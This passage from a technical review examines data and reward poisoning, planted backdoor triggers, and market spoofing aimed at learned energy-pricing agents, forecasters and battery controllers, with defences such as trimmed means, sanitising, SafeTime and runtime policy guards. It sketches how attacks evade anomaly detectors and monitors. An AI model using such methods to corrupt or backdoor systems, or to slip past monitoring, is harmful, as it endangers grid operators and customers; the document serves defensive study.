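| End of the event | 0.981 | 58.9 Hz | 59.5 Hz |

Both values are outside the protective relays' limits, so the relays could shut down the microgrid's generators or disconnect the microgrid from the city's network.

A simple limit on the customer's device, such as refusing any payment above 10 dollars per kilowatt-hour, would have stopped this offer. Genuine payments in the building's data were between 1 and 2 dollars, so a fiftyfold increase means at least 50. The size of the response is uncertain, because the straight-line model was based on payments in that genuine range and nobody knows how customers would react to 50 dollars. A change of three megawatts would also matter far less on a large interconnected grid. The more general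 risk is that many devices start and stop at the same moment. An aggregator could reduce this risk by staggering their start and end times, though Acharya and colleagues did not test this.

A false offer can also poison the training data after the event. Suppose the aggregator offers 1.50 dollars, but a customer receives an offer of 3 dollars and cuts 30 kilowatts. The aggregator records a 30-kilowatt cut for an offer of 1.50 dollars and learns a slope of 20 kilowatts per dollar instead of 10. At the next event, it pays too little and misses its target. If each device returned the offer it received along with its response, the aggregator could discard mismatched records before training.

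### A pricing agent that ran at a loss

In *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing*, Gunn, Jang and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that learns by reward to set energy prices in microgrids, the case that Agah and colleagues later included in their review. The agent tries to maximise its profit. Its customers are prosumers, who both use and produce electricity, and the agent learns from their controllers' records.

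False data from a small fraction of those controllers significantly slowed the agent's learning, and larger alterations made it run at a loss. The prosumers also paid more for energy, used their batteries less and had higher peaks in demand. The batteries still worked, but a pricing agent that has learned the wrong pattern of prices can set prices that leave little to gain from using them.

In the aggregator's case, inflated demand response payments benefit the honest customers for as long as the programme lasts, whereas badly learned energy prices hurt both the customers and the company that sets them. An engineer can inspect the aggregator's formula, which has two numbers per customer. Errors build up differently in a reinforcement learner because its policy also determines which prices it tries next, so early false records affect the data it collects later.

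### Removing the most influential records

The defence that Gunn and colleagues propose works on the agent's training records, called trajectories. Each trajectory is a sequence of observations, prices and rewards. For each one, the learning algorithm calculates a contribution g, which indicates how the policy's parameters θ should change to earn more. It then averages the contributions and takes a step in that direction:

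new θ = old θ + η × average of all g

The defence identifies the trajectories with the largest influence on this average and removes them before the step. In a simplified example, five trajectories affect whether the agent raises the evening price, contributing +2, +3, +1, +2 and −18. The average is −2, so the agent lowers the price. Removing the −18 trajectory changes the average to +2, so the agent raises the price.

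The method needs no list of known attacks and no clean data for comparison. It targets the large effect that each false record must have for a few of them to reverse the learning process.

Accurate records can also have a large effect. The −18 might come from a home with an unusually large battery, or from the coldest evening of the year, when a higher price reduced demand only slightly but led many customers to leave. Deleting it would leave the agent with a policy for average evenings and no experience of the ones that matter most to the grid. The Finnish day of false prices in 2023 and the cold spell the following January would both have produced influential records, but only those from the day of false prices should have been removed.

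Deleting a fixed number of records every time slightly slows the agent's learning on ordinary days. If the five contributions were +2, +3, +1, +2 and +2, removing the largest would lower the average from 2 to 1.75. The fixed number can also be too small. If two of the five records contribute −18 and the defence removes only one, the average of the rest is still negative. The defence may also miss many small alterations, since no single record stands out.

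An operator could reduce the first problem by setting influential records aside instead of deleting them. A person could then check whether the weather, the published price or neighbouring homes explain each unusual response, and return the genuine records to the training data. This would work for an agent that retrains once a week but not for one that learns continuously.

### Medians, and customers who really are different

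Another option is to keep all the records but combine them in a way that limits the effect of extreme values. The plain average is vulnerable because, as *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains, it gives every contribution equal weight. In the five-customer example, the slopes of 10, 10, 11, 9 and 10 have a mean and a median (middle value) of 10. If one 10 becomes a 2, the mean falls to 8.4 but the median stays at 10.

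The trimmed mean lies between the two. It removes the k lowest and k highest values and averages the rest. The table shows all three when false records turn one or more of the 10s into 2s, with k set to 1.

| False slopes | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One | 8.4 | 9.7 | 10 |
| Two | 6.8 | 7 | 9 |
| Three | 5.2 | 4.3 | 2 |

The median resists false values best until they form the majority, and then it does worst. With three false slopes out of five, an aggregator using the median would offer 7.50 dollars for its 75 kilowatts, compared with 2.88 dollars using the mean. The trimmed mean fails with fewer false values because it removes only one low value. *KeTS* (2025) states that a trimmed mean must remove at least as many values from each end as there are malicious participants, so trimming can work only if they make up less than half.

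The risk from poisoned data depends on the share of participants who send it at each event. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) makes this point about systems whose participants come and go, and it also applies to demand response, where customers can decline an event. If 15 of 50 customers send false data, they are a 30% minority overall, but if 11 of them are among only 20 customers who take part in an event, they are a majority and the median for that event is unreliable. With few participants, trimming can also remove honest values that the estimate needs.

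A harder problem is that an aggregator's customers differ for legitimate reasons. Suppose the five true slopes are 2, 4, 5, 9 and 30, where the last belongs to a cold store. The mean is 10 and the total is 50, as before, but the median is 5. An aggregator that multiplied the median by five would assume a total of 25 and offer 3 dollars instead of 1.50, even without an attack. Such differences are realistic, since reductions in Acharya and colleagues' data ranged from 5 to 50 kilowatts. Medians are safer when taken within groups of similar customers, or when each slope is first divided by the customer's kilowatts of installed equipment.

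The median also gives the wrong answer when an unusual report is true, because a robust estimate protects against false records but loses some ability to detect real change. If the fifth customer's slope really has fallen to 2, an aggregator that keeps assuming 10 will offer 1.50 dollars, receive 63 kilowatts instead of 75, and owe a penalty for the missing 12.

False values that stay close to normal are hard to detect. If an attacker lowers the slopes of 30% of customers by a sixth, the false slopes are still well within the range of honest customers, which spans a factor of ten. *Compression Footprints* warns that modern attacks use contributions that look plausible but still bias robust rules. The median limits how far such values can move the estimate but doesn't identify them.

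Researchers developed most of these rules for federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their proposed changes to it. Some rules, such as Krum, compare whole proposed changes instead of taking the median of each number separately. Krum selects the change that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. Its standard analysis requires at least 2f + 3 participants if f of them may be malicious, which allows for one malicious participant among five, or 23 among 50.

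### Data sanitising

Data sanitising removes suspect records instead of giving them less weight. The basic procedure is to describe normal records, remove any record that lies beyond a set distance from that description, and fit the model again. The first step is the weak point because the description has to come from data that may already contain false records.

Suppose five similar customers report cuts of 14, 15, 15, 16 and 3 kilowatts at the same payment, and the report of 3 is false. The mean is 12.6 and the standard deviation is 4.8. The false report is only two standard deviations below the mean, partly because it increases the standard deviation, so a common limit of three would accept it. The median is 15, and the median distance from it is 1. The false report is 12 away, twelve times the median distance, so it stands out clearly.

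Acharya and colleagues describe a more formal version from the machine-learning literature, which estimates the probability distribution of the genuine records within the mixed data. They also mention an approach that stops updating the model once it detects false samples. Freezing the model prevents further damage, but an aggregator that kept using last summer's slopes would misjudge customers who had since bought batteries or electric cars. Anyone able to trigger the detection could also keep the model out of date.

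Sanitising is more reliable with a small set of trusted records. An aggregator could install independently checked meters at some customers' sites and compare everyone else with them. If slopes typically differ from the average by half its size, the average from ten trusted customers is uncertain by about 16%, far too coarse to confirm a 5% shift. Reducing the uncertainty to 2.5% would take 400 customers. Measuring changes in the same trusted customers over time would take fewer, because permanent differences between them cancel out.

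It is doubtful how well these defences work in practice. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, note that sanitising data, using trusted data and robust estimation all stop some attacks but generally remain vulnerable to poisoning. In one study that Agah and colleagues reviewed, false training data damaged a demand forecast even though detectors were in place. Another, on demand forecasts trained by federated learning, used clustering to separate poisoned contributions from honest ones. Agah and colleagues found that papers on poisoning in power grids propose new defences less often than papers on evasion do.

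### A guarantee for rewards that may be false

Besides removing false records, a defender can have the learner choose a policy that does reasonably well even if its rewards are wrong. The threat is serious in theory. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) proved that an attacker can make a learner with a finite table of situations and actions adopt any policy the attacker chooses by changing only the stored rewards.

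Banihashem and colleagues assume that the attacker wants the learner to adopt one particular policy and changes the rewards as little as possible to achieve this. The altered rewards make that policy look best by a fixed margin. Because the change is minimal, it has a structure that the learner can use to work out what the true rewards could be.

For example, a pricing programme might choose between a low payment, which actually earns 8 a day, and a high payment, which earns 2. The poisoned records show 4 for the low payment and 6 for the high one. An unprotected programme therefore always offers the high payment and earns 2 a day instead of the 6 in the records.

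The method measures the size of a change by the sum of its squares, so the smallest change that reverses the order of the two rewards lowers one and raises the other by the same amount, here 4. The altered rewards therefore add up to 10, as the true ones do. A learner that uses this fact can offer each payment half the time and earn 5 on average, however the 10 is really divided.

For larger problems, the learner looks for actions that appear worse than the recommended one by exactly the margin, since a minimal attack leaves such traces. It then solves an optimisation problem for the policy with the best worst-case result. The guarantee is

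true score of the defended policy ≥ its score under the poisoned rewards

The learner can calculate the right-hand side in advance without the true rewards, which gives a minimum for its true result. Without the defence, that result can be arbitrarily bad.

Banihashem and colleagues also compare the losses with and without the defence. In the most favourable case, in which actions do not affect which situation comes next, the limit is

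loss with defence ≤ ½ × (loss without defence + margin) + apparent sacrifice − margin

or the apparent sacrifice itself, if that is larger. The apparent sacrifice is what the defence seems to give up according to the poisoned rewards. In the example, the loss without defence is 8 − 2 = 6, the margin is 2 and the apparent sacrifice is 6 − 5 = 1. The limit is therefore ½ × 8 + 1 − 2 = 3, which is exactly what the defended learner loses by earning 5 instead of 8. Where actions strongly affect later situations, this comparison can break down, and the defended policy may lose more than the attacker's policy would have.

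Everything depends on a good upper limit for the margin, which the learner has to choose without knowing whether an attack took place:

- If the limit is too low, the learner takes the poisoned rewards for genuine ones and adopts the attacker's policy. In the example, any limit below 2 has this effect, and the programme earns 2.
- If the limit is high and the rewards are genuine, the learner may give up the best policy for no reason. If the payments really earned 4 and 6, offering each half the time would earn 5 instead of 6.

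In a toy simulation with four situations and two actions, the undefended learner estimated its score at 0.11 but got −0.42. The defended learner got 0.03, and the best possible score was 0.34. The defence also helped considerably in two other simulated problems, with 9 and 18 situations, as long as the limit was high enough.

Random errors in the rewards after the attack weakened the defence, because they blurred the exact margins it uses to detect suspicious actions. A wider tolerance made the defence more robust to noise but could lower its score when there was none. This sensitivity to noise is a serious weakness for electricity pricing, since profits vary daily with the weather and customers' habits.

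The method's other assumptions are also unrealistic for a pricing programme. It needs a finite list of situations and actions, and knowledge of how each action leads from one situation to the next. Customer responses, temperatures and prices vary continuously, and Banihashem and colleagues left larger problems that need neural networks to future work. A guarantee against minimal changes towards one target policy would also not cover the attack on Gunn and colleagues' pricing agent, which aimed to slow learning or cause losses.

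### What has been tested on energy pricing

Acharya and colleagues said in 2021 that they knew of no defence against poisoning designed for demand response programmes. The closest exception is the defence by Gunn and colleagues, which removes influential records and was built for a system that learns to set energy prices. A search of public sources up to December 2026 found no later test of this defence on energy pricing, and no such test of the guarantee by Banihashem and colleagues.

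Two more recent papers study reward and data poisoning in general. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) identifies which problems in a class with linear structure can be corrupted by reward poisoning and which resist it without any defence. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds calibrated random noise during training and trains several versions of the policy. The noise limits how much any record can affect the result, so the method can certify single actions as well as the whole policy. The certificates cover changes to individual steps and to entire trajectories, so unlike the 2021 guarantee they do not depend on the attacker aiming for one particular policy.

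*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) is probably the most directly useful work for an aggregator. It calculates certified upper limits on the damage from an attacker who watches a system learn and adapts the false data in response, for tasks that include estimating an average. One of the two defences it analyses is regularisation, which holds an estimate close to a value chosen in advance. If the aggregator in the five-customer example gave last year's average slope of 10 the weight of five extra customers, the false 2 would lower the estimate to 9.2 instead of 8.4. A genuine fall to 8.4 would also show up as only 9.2 at first. The certified limits help the aggregator choose this weight by measuring how much protection it gains from the slower response.

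Energy researchers have tested poisoning on other learned systems. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) compared how three kinds of learned power-flow optimiser withstand false training data in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* simulated reward poisoning, among other attacks, on a controller for voltage and frequency.

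The closest work to a robust price-setter is *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026), which trains a shared security controller for several microgrids. It combines their contributions using a trimmed mean, assuming that fewer than a quarter are corrupt. Unlike a median, it also weights each microgrid by the reward it achieves and the quality of its attack detection, so one that constantly raises false alarms loses influence. An aggregator could similarly give more weight to customers whose reported reductions match the load measured on their street.

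Researchers could run such a test on pricing without new equipment, using either the simulator from *Towards Affordable Energy* or the pricing rule from *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response*. That rule learns from average consumption, which a single false report can easily shift.

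## Hidden triggers planted in forecasters and control policies

False customer responses change a price-setting programme's behaviour every day, so an operator can look for a drift in payments or profits. A backdoor causes little or no drift, because the model works normally until the planted pattern appears. If a forecaster is off by 5% on ordinary days and by 60% on the two days a year when the pattern appears, its average error for the year is 5.3%, compared with 5% in a test on clean records.

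### A false solar forecast in a local power network

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in forecasters used to run local power networks and simulated the consequences. The forecasters predict energy, such as the next day's solar output, not prices. An optimiser then uses the forecasts to schedule the equipment, and it responds to price by trying to buy when the tariff is low. The simulation runs that schedule against the true output.

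The figures in the table are averages from simulations on four standard test networks with 13 to 123 nodes. Each one measures how far the result was above the best possible one. For voltage control, "cost" means a score that combines power losses and penalties for voltage violations.

| Task | Extra cost, clean forecaster | Extra cost, backdoor active |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 87.3% |
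| Storage and grid purchases under time-of-use prices | 1.3% | 18.5% |
| Both combined, with flexible car charging | 3.1% | 27.8% |

In one simulated day on the 33-node network, the backdoored forecaster predicted too much solar power. The storage did not charge as much as it needed to, the operator cut and interrupted car charging in the evening, and the network bought electricity at peak prices. The settings of the voltage equipment did not change, so an engineer who monitored only those would have noticed nothing. In a variant where the operator could not cut car charging in real time, the optimiser found no workable schedule.

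As with the factories' price forecasts, larger forecast errors did not always mean more damage. An older backdoor distorted the forecasts more than the new one but did less damage to the network. In the combined task, the new backdoor did about 1.7 times as much damage per unit of distortion. An alarm based on average forecast error would therefore rank the older backdoor as the more serious of the two, when it was the less harmful.

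On clean inputs, the backdoored forecasters' average error was 4–16% higher than a clean model's, a gap that an operator without a clean model for comparison could easily miss. Chen and colleagues also tested two anomaly detectors trained on clean data and measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned record a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. Both detectors scored about 0.50 on the new backdoor, no better than guessing, and 0.52 to 0.73 on two older ones. Physical checks caught the older attacks' nighttime solar output but almost nothing in the new attack.

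Securing either the training data or the live inputs would have blocked this attack. The study did not test ways to remove the backdoor, and it did not test a backdoor in a price forecaster.

### Backdoors in game-playing agents

Research on backdoors in reinforcement learning began with games. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, trace it to TrojDRL (2019), which showed that a small amount of poisoned data could plant hidden behaviour in a learned policy. In their own tests, an agent that normally scored 445 in the Atari game Breakout scored 33 when such a backdoor was active. BACKDOORL (2021) extended the attack to contests in which an opponent's moves trigger the backdoor, and MARNet (2022) extended it to teams of cooperating agents. BAFFLE (2024) poisoned the stored records that some policies learn from instead of live practice, which is probably the closest of these cases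 to a battery controller trained on a company's logs.

### Records of where the data came from

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, recommends combining careful data sourcing and checks on a model's origin with monitoring during use. It offers this as advice, without a measured success rate. It also warns that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models that it uses.

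For a price-responsive controller, such record-keeping could work as follows:

1. The operator stores each record with its source, its arrival time and a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the record.
2. Each version of the model comes with a list of the records used to train it.
3. Before retraining, the operator recalculates the fingerprints and compares past day-ahead prices with the published auction results.
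4. If a source turns out to be corrupt, the operator identifies every model that used it and trains replacements without it.

There is no published figure to check a household's consumption against, and a fingerprint can't show that a reading was already false when it arrived. If a reading was false, the records still limit how many models the operator has to distrust.

### Why older defences miss planted patterns

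Data sanitising works poorly against backdoors in forecasters. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted thirteen defences from other kinds of machine learning and tested them on recorded traffic, weather and electricity-transformer data.

Many of these defences assess each time window as a whole. In the tests, an attack altered only 30% of the data series, and the unaltered series made the window look normal. Other defences look for examples that the model learns unusually quickly or slowly, but the forecasters soon predicted poisoned windows as accurately as clean ones. Checks on live inputs did little better than guessing, with a best average AUC of 0.551, and made forecasting 4 to 100 times slower.

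Nguyen and colleagues therefore built a defence that judges each series separately:

1. A helper model learns to predict backwards, from later values to earlier ones. The planted link runs forwards in time, so poisoned windows tend to be harder to predict in reverse.
2. The defence measures how closely each window resembles its nearest neighbours, because poisoned windows tend to be unusually alike.
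3. The forecaster trains first on windows that pass both tests.
4. The defence gradually adds more windows, up to half the data. It picks those that the forecaster predicts well from among those least like the windows still under suspicion.

The score in the second step is the average of 1 − r over a window's nearest neighbours, where r is a correlation that gives most weight to the boundary between past and future. A low score is suspicious. Correlations that average 0.98 give a score of 0.02, while correlations that average 0.70 give 0.30.

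On the transformer data, the defence worked well against a simple attack. It made triggered forecasts miss the attacker's target by six times as much as before, while ordinary error rose by 8%. Against a more advanced attack, the distance from the target grew by only 80% and ordinary error rose by 14%. The best of the older defences did almost as well against this attack, but it needed trusted data.

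### Relabelling suspicious series

Likeness is weak evidence in electricity data because ordinary days are so alike. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, found that short stretches of clean electricity data typically had a correlation of about 0.9 with the same stretch on the next day. Their defence, SafeTime, therefore looks for patterns that recur more than the daily routine explains:

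excess recurrence = average match at suspicious moments − average match at the same time on other days

Suppose the stretches around several suspicious moments at six in the evening match at 0.95. If six o'clock on other days matches at 0.90, the excess is only 0.05, but if it matches at 0.30, the excess is 0.65. The defence relies on the fact that, to teach a forecaster a false response, an attacker must put false outcomes in the training data, and these must have something in common for the model to learn.

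SafeTime works through the data before training:

1. It picks out movements that are unusual for the time of day.
2. It calculates the excess recurrence, both within each series and across groups of series.
3. It identifies the affected series. When it tests one member of a group, it builds the comparison from the other members, so that a series can't provide the evidence against itself.
4. It predicts each suspect series from series not under suspicion, and checks whether the strange pattern remains in the part they can't explain.
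5. It replaces every training outcome in a flagged series with an estimate from the unflagged ones.
6. The operator trains any forecaster on the corrected outcomes.

The estimate in the fifth step is a weighted sum of the other series at the same moment:

estimated value = β₀ + β₁ × series 1 + β₂ × series 2 + …

The defence does not need to find the trigger. It leaves the inputs unchanged, so a trigger that remains in the data now precedes a normal outcome, and the forecaster learns to ignore it.

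Obioma and colleagues tested it on recorded traffic, weather and electricity data with six forecaster designs. The table shows the average results for the more successful of the two attacks in their main comparison. An attack counts as successful when the forecast is closer to the attacker's target than to the actual outcome. This occurred in 15.1% of cases even without a trigger.

| Defence | Attack success | Change in ordinary error |
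|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | none |
| Smoothing the inputs | 77.6% | +1.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the suspect data | 78.3% | +2.9% |
| Fine-tuning on trusted data | 55.2% | −6.0% |
| Pruning and fine-tuning on trusted data | 35.4% | −5.0% |
| The defence by Nguyen's group | 31.1% | +3.9% |
| SafeTime | 13.8% | −8.0% |

On the electricity data alone, SafeTime cut the attack's success rate from 85.4% to 2.3%. It also cut the forecasters' error on clean inputs by 30%, because the poisoning had raised it to about two-thirds above the error of forecasters trained on clean data. An operator could have noticed the backdoor from this higher error, but only with a clean model for comparison. The whole defence took about 13 minutes on one processor core.

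SafeTime is weak against a backdoor in a single series. When the simulated attacker knew the entire defence, one of 96 attacked electricity series escaped detection, and the backdoor in it kept at least 90% of its effect. SafeTime also raises false alarms. It flagged 8 of 21 unaltered weather series, and replacing their outcomes raised the error by 4.4%. In one attack on the weather data, it wrongly flagged nine series, and ordinary error tripled.

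This method suits an aggregator with hundreds of similar meters, because most meters can be estimated from the others. It is not well suited to a price forecaster that has only one series each for past prices, demand, wind and solar. Obioma and colleagues tested four published attacks, but not the one Chen and colleagues designed for power networks, and they measured forecasts without running any schedules.

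### Retraining on trusted data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. The table shows that fine-tuning on the suspect records hardly helps, because they contain the same misleading examples. Trusted records help more, especially after pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean inputs hardly use. These tests adjusted only the forecaster's last layer, so retraining more layers might work better. Even forecasters trained from scratch on clean data landed closer to the attacker's target in 23% of triggered cases, since a strange enough input can mislead an unpoisoned model too.

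Policies are harder to repair. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, retraining raised the Breakout score under attack from 33 to 309, still well below the normal 445. In Pong, it raised the score only from 2 to 3, compared with a normal 17. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. A company with a trusted archive would probably do better to discard a suspect battery controller and train a new one, which takes far less compute for a small model than for a large language model.

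### Comparing and probing finished models

A second forecaster can expose a backdoor when its forecasts differ from the first's, but only if the two were trained on different data. The attacks tested by Obioma and colleagues worked on all six forecaster designs, so two different networks trained on the same poisoned records could make the same mistake. If one is trained on weather data from a second supplier, a backdoor planted in the first supplier's data should make their forecasts differ. That difference would appear only once the trigger did, however, and forecasters without backdoors also differ on days that are hard to forecast.

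An inspector can check a model for a hidden trigger before the trigger appears in its inputs. The TrojAI teams developed two main ways to do this. In weight analysis, the inspector looks for unusual statistics in the model's parameters. This is fast, and it works best on small models when the inspector has a set of reference models. In trigger inversion, the inspector searches for an input pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour. This takes much more computing but worked better on larger models.

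TrojAI's three rounds on reinforcement learning used policies for simulated tasks such as navigation. The detectors' average AUCs were 0.989, 0.947 and 0.950, but these averages include only detectors that met a performance threshold. In the second round, the detectors correctly classified 95% of the policies that earned lower rewards in normal use and 85% of those that earned higher ones, so policies that perform better may be harder to classify. An aggregator would also have to train its own reference set of clean and backdoored battery policies.

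Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, describe a European Space Agency competition to find triggers in forecasters of spacecraft data. More than 200 teams received a clean model and 45 suspect versions of it, one of which was a decoy without a backdoor. The best teams mostly probed the suspect models directly:

1. They recorded the forecast f(x) for an ordinary input x.
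2. They added a candidate pattern δ and measured the response, f(x + δ) − f(x).
3. They adjusted the pattern to get a stronger and more consistent response, and repeated the test at different points in the data.
4. They discarded any series to which the model did not clearly respond.

The winner's average error was 0.044, compared with 0.173 for submitting no trigger. Only half the teams did better than submitting no trigger. The winning method took 13 hours for the 45 models, while the runner-up scored 0.051 in one hour. The teams knew the length of the trigger and that the forecast would imitate it, which a real inspector would not know. The organisers had expected some leading teams to compare the clean and suspect models' parameters, and could not tell whether nobody had tried this or it had failed.

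A person still needs to interpret a reconstructed pattern. A price forecaster should react strongly to a sudden fall in wind power, for example, so a strong reaction isn't proof of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that models also develop "natural" trojans, which are false shortcuts learned from ordinary data without any attacker.

### Guarding a policy while it runs

If nobody can show that a policy is clean, a second program can monitor what it does. The one by Yu and colleagues starts from clean runs, in which it records the average probability μ of each action and its usual variation σ. During operation, it compares the policy's current probabilities p with that record:

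drift = ½ × Σ [(p − μ) ÷ σ]²

A battery might normally charge with a probability of 0.3, hold with 0.4 and discharge with 0.3, each varying by 0.1. If the probabilities change to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the drift is ½ × (16 + 4 + 4) = 12. The guard's limit is the drift that only 5% of clean steps exceed. After five steps in a row above the limit, the guard starts replacing actions with the one most common at that step in clean runs. By default, it does this half the time.

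In Breakout, the guard raised the score under attack from 33 to 518, which is above the normal 445 but within the large variation between games. A rival method that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy reached 571, but it took almost seven hours, compared with 35 minutes for the guard, and did worse when the trigger was spread over several steps. Another method removes any part of the policy's inputs that falls outside the range of safe observations. It cut the score to 212 even without an attack.

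*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) explains that such input checks have difficulty with triggers spread over several steps, because no single observation needs to look wrong. It instead uses planning, simulating possible sequences of actions to find harmful behaviour and steer away from it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) learns a statistical model of normal behaviour and flags the steps that model is most uncertain about. It doesn't need the policy's parameters, so an aggregator could in principle use it on a manufacturer's sealed software. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), by contrast, needs access to the network because it looks for triggers in the activity of the artificial neurons.

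Yu and colleagues tested their guard on games and simulated contests, and using it on a battery would raise new problems. On a day of extreme prices like 3 December 2026, a guard calibrated on ordinary days could wrongly flag the right response as a backdoor and make the battery follow its usual timetable. Comparing each action only with actions at similar prices and battery charges might help, but there would be few clean examples from extreme days. Because of the five-step rule, a controller that acts every hour could also follow a backdoor for four hours before the guard stepped in, and the evening peak might be over by then.

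## Distorted prices in markets of learning traders

A learned controller can receive a distorted price even if nobody has tampered with a device or its data. Utilities set prices and traders influence them, so either can mislead other people's controllers just by taking part in the market. The victims usually have to pay the distorted price, as households did after the Finnish and German errors. Researchers have simulated a utility that quotes households unfair prices and a trader that places orders it does not want filled.

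### A utility that quotes two prices

Mukherjee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *VAE-GAN Based Price Manipulation in Coordinated Local Energy Markets*, simulated neighbourhoods of 20 and 100 households that share surplus electricity. Each household had a reinforcement learning agent that observed the household's demand, solar output, battery charge and the price, and chose to buy, sell or do nothing. The market divided any surplus among households in proportion to their need, and the utility supplied any shortfall or bought any excess.

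Each household's result was

benefit = energy sold × selling price − energy bought × buying price

In normal operation, the prices for buyers and sellers both equalled a French auction price. The manipulating utility charged buyers more than this price and paid sellers less, which is consistent with the study's benefit equation and reported losses. One passage in the study describes the reverse, but lower prices for buyers and higher prices for sellers would have made households better off.

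The table shows the average benefit per household over 48 simulated hours, in euros.

| Equipment | 20 households, normal | 20 households, distorted | 100 households, normal | 100 households, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No panels or battery | −14.08 | −27.87 | −14.28 | −28.22 |
| Battery only | −5.40 | −13.31 | 0.69 | −7.51 |
| Panels only | 3.29 | 1.06 | 8.03 | 7.08 |
| Panels and battery | 3.04 | 0.64 | 8.01 | 6.99 |

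Households without panels or a battery made up 38% of the larger market but bore about 69% of the total loss. They were the least flexible customers and lost the most because they had to buy all their electricity, whatever the price. In Kortmann and Cramer's simulations, by contrast, flexible factories had the most to lose from false prices. The larger market reduced losses for households with panels, but not for those without them.

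### Overcharging or a change in behaviour

These losses can have two causes. The household may pay a worse price for the same trades, or it may trade differently because of the price:

extra loss = (old trades at true prices − old trades at distorted prices) + (old trades at distorted prices − new trades at distorted prices)

Suppose a household with a battery buys 6 kilowatt-hours at 20 cents and sells 4 at 30 cents, so it breaks even. If the utility charges 30 cents and pays 24, the same trades lose 84 cents. If the household instead buys 3 kilowatt-hours and sells 1, it loses 66 cents. Overcharging costs it 84 cents, and trading less recovers 18 of them. (The example ignores energy lost in the battery.)

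Households with neither panels nor a battery lost money only because they were overcharged. They had no flexible appliances in the model and their actions did not change, so the near doubling of their costs means they paid about 98% more per kilowatt-hour on average. A fixed rule would have lost just as much as a learned policy, so this loss, the largest in the study, isn't evidence that learning makes a household vulnerable.

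Behaviour did change among households with only a battery. In the 100-household market, those with 5-kilowatt-hour batteries did nothing in 7.7% of periods, up from 4.0%. With 13-kilowatt-hour batteries, the share rose from 3.3% to 4.7%. Over 48 hours, that is less than two extra idle hours for the small battery and less than one for the large, so worse prices probably caused most of this group's loss too. As the example shows, trading less can also be the right response to a bad price. Mukherjee and colleagues did not report how much of the loss came from each cause.

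The batteries in the model lose 30% of the energy when charging and 30% of the remainder when discharging. A household gets back only 49% of what it buys, so it has to sell at more than twice the purchase price to make a profit. A more efficient battery would trade more, and its owner might have more to lose from a distorted price. The results for households with only panels are hard to interpret, because the study lists them as having no battery but reports that battery size affected their behaviour.

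Mukherjee and colleagues gave the agents no defence and left that problem to future work. They assumed that the utility knew every household's demand, generation and storage policy. Keeping some of this information private might not help much, since any utility that bills by smart meter knows who is buying and who is selling.

### Orders placed to mislead

On an exchange, prices come from many traders' orders to buy or sell at a stated price. The exchange lists unfilled orders in an order book, which many automated traders read to predict where the price will go. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that other traders see demand or supply that doesn't exist.

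Spoofing has occurred in real electricity markets. Mondo Visione's *The Bulgarian Energy Regulator (EWRC) Fines Energy Supply €84,486* (2023) reports that the trading company Energy Supply spoofed the Bulgarian intraday market from January 2021 to March 2022. It is unknown whether this misled any learned controllers. Most home batteries don't read an order book, but an aggregator or a large battery that trades during the day may.

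The most detailed simulations concern financial markets. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated markets with 28 or 65 honest traders who bought and sold a single security. Some traders relied only on their own estimate of its value. Others also learned from the orders that had recently succeeded or failed, and chose the price with the highest expected gain:

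expected gain when buying = (own valuation − price offered) × estimated chance of a deal

Suppose a trader values one unit at 100 and estimates a 70% chance of buying at 94 and a 90% chance at 97. The expected gains are 4.2 and 2.7, so it offers 94. If false buy orders make competition look stronger, its estimates might fall to 35% and 80%. The expected gains are then 2.1 and 2.4, so it offers 97 and pays more than it needed to.

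These traders learned from as few as two recent trades, so their training data and their current inputs were nearly the same. This makes data poisoning hard to distinguish from input manipulation. The research group described spoofing as poisoning in 2018 and as an attack at decision time in 2021.

Prices rose in every simulated market after the false buy orders appeared, and they rose more with 28 traders than with 65. The distortion tended to grow when most traders learned from the order book, because each trader's higher offer seemed to confirm what the others believed, but it faded when most traders did not learn from the book. A fleet of batteries running the same learned policy could have the same weakness.

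| Change in total gains | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Traders who learned from the book | −184 | −238 |
| Traders who ignored the book | +19 | +40 |
| Highest possible gains from trade, for scale | 18,389 | 43,526 |

The net loss was 0.9% of the possible gains in the smaller market and 0.5% in the larger one. A manipulator who traded one unit earned only about 4 more than they would have by making the same kind of trade honestly.

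Traders would have lost more by giving up on learning than they lost to spoofing. In a calm market with 28 traders, spoofing lowered gains by less than 1% when traders could learn from the order book, while preventing everyone from learning lowered them by about 7%. When traders could choose their strategy again after spoofing began, the share who learned in this market fell only from about 90% to 78%, which left enough learners for spoofing to keep working.

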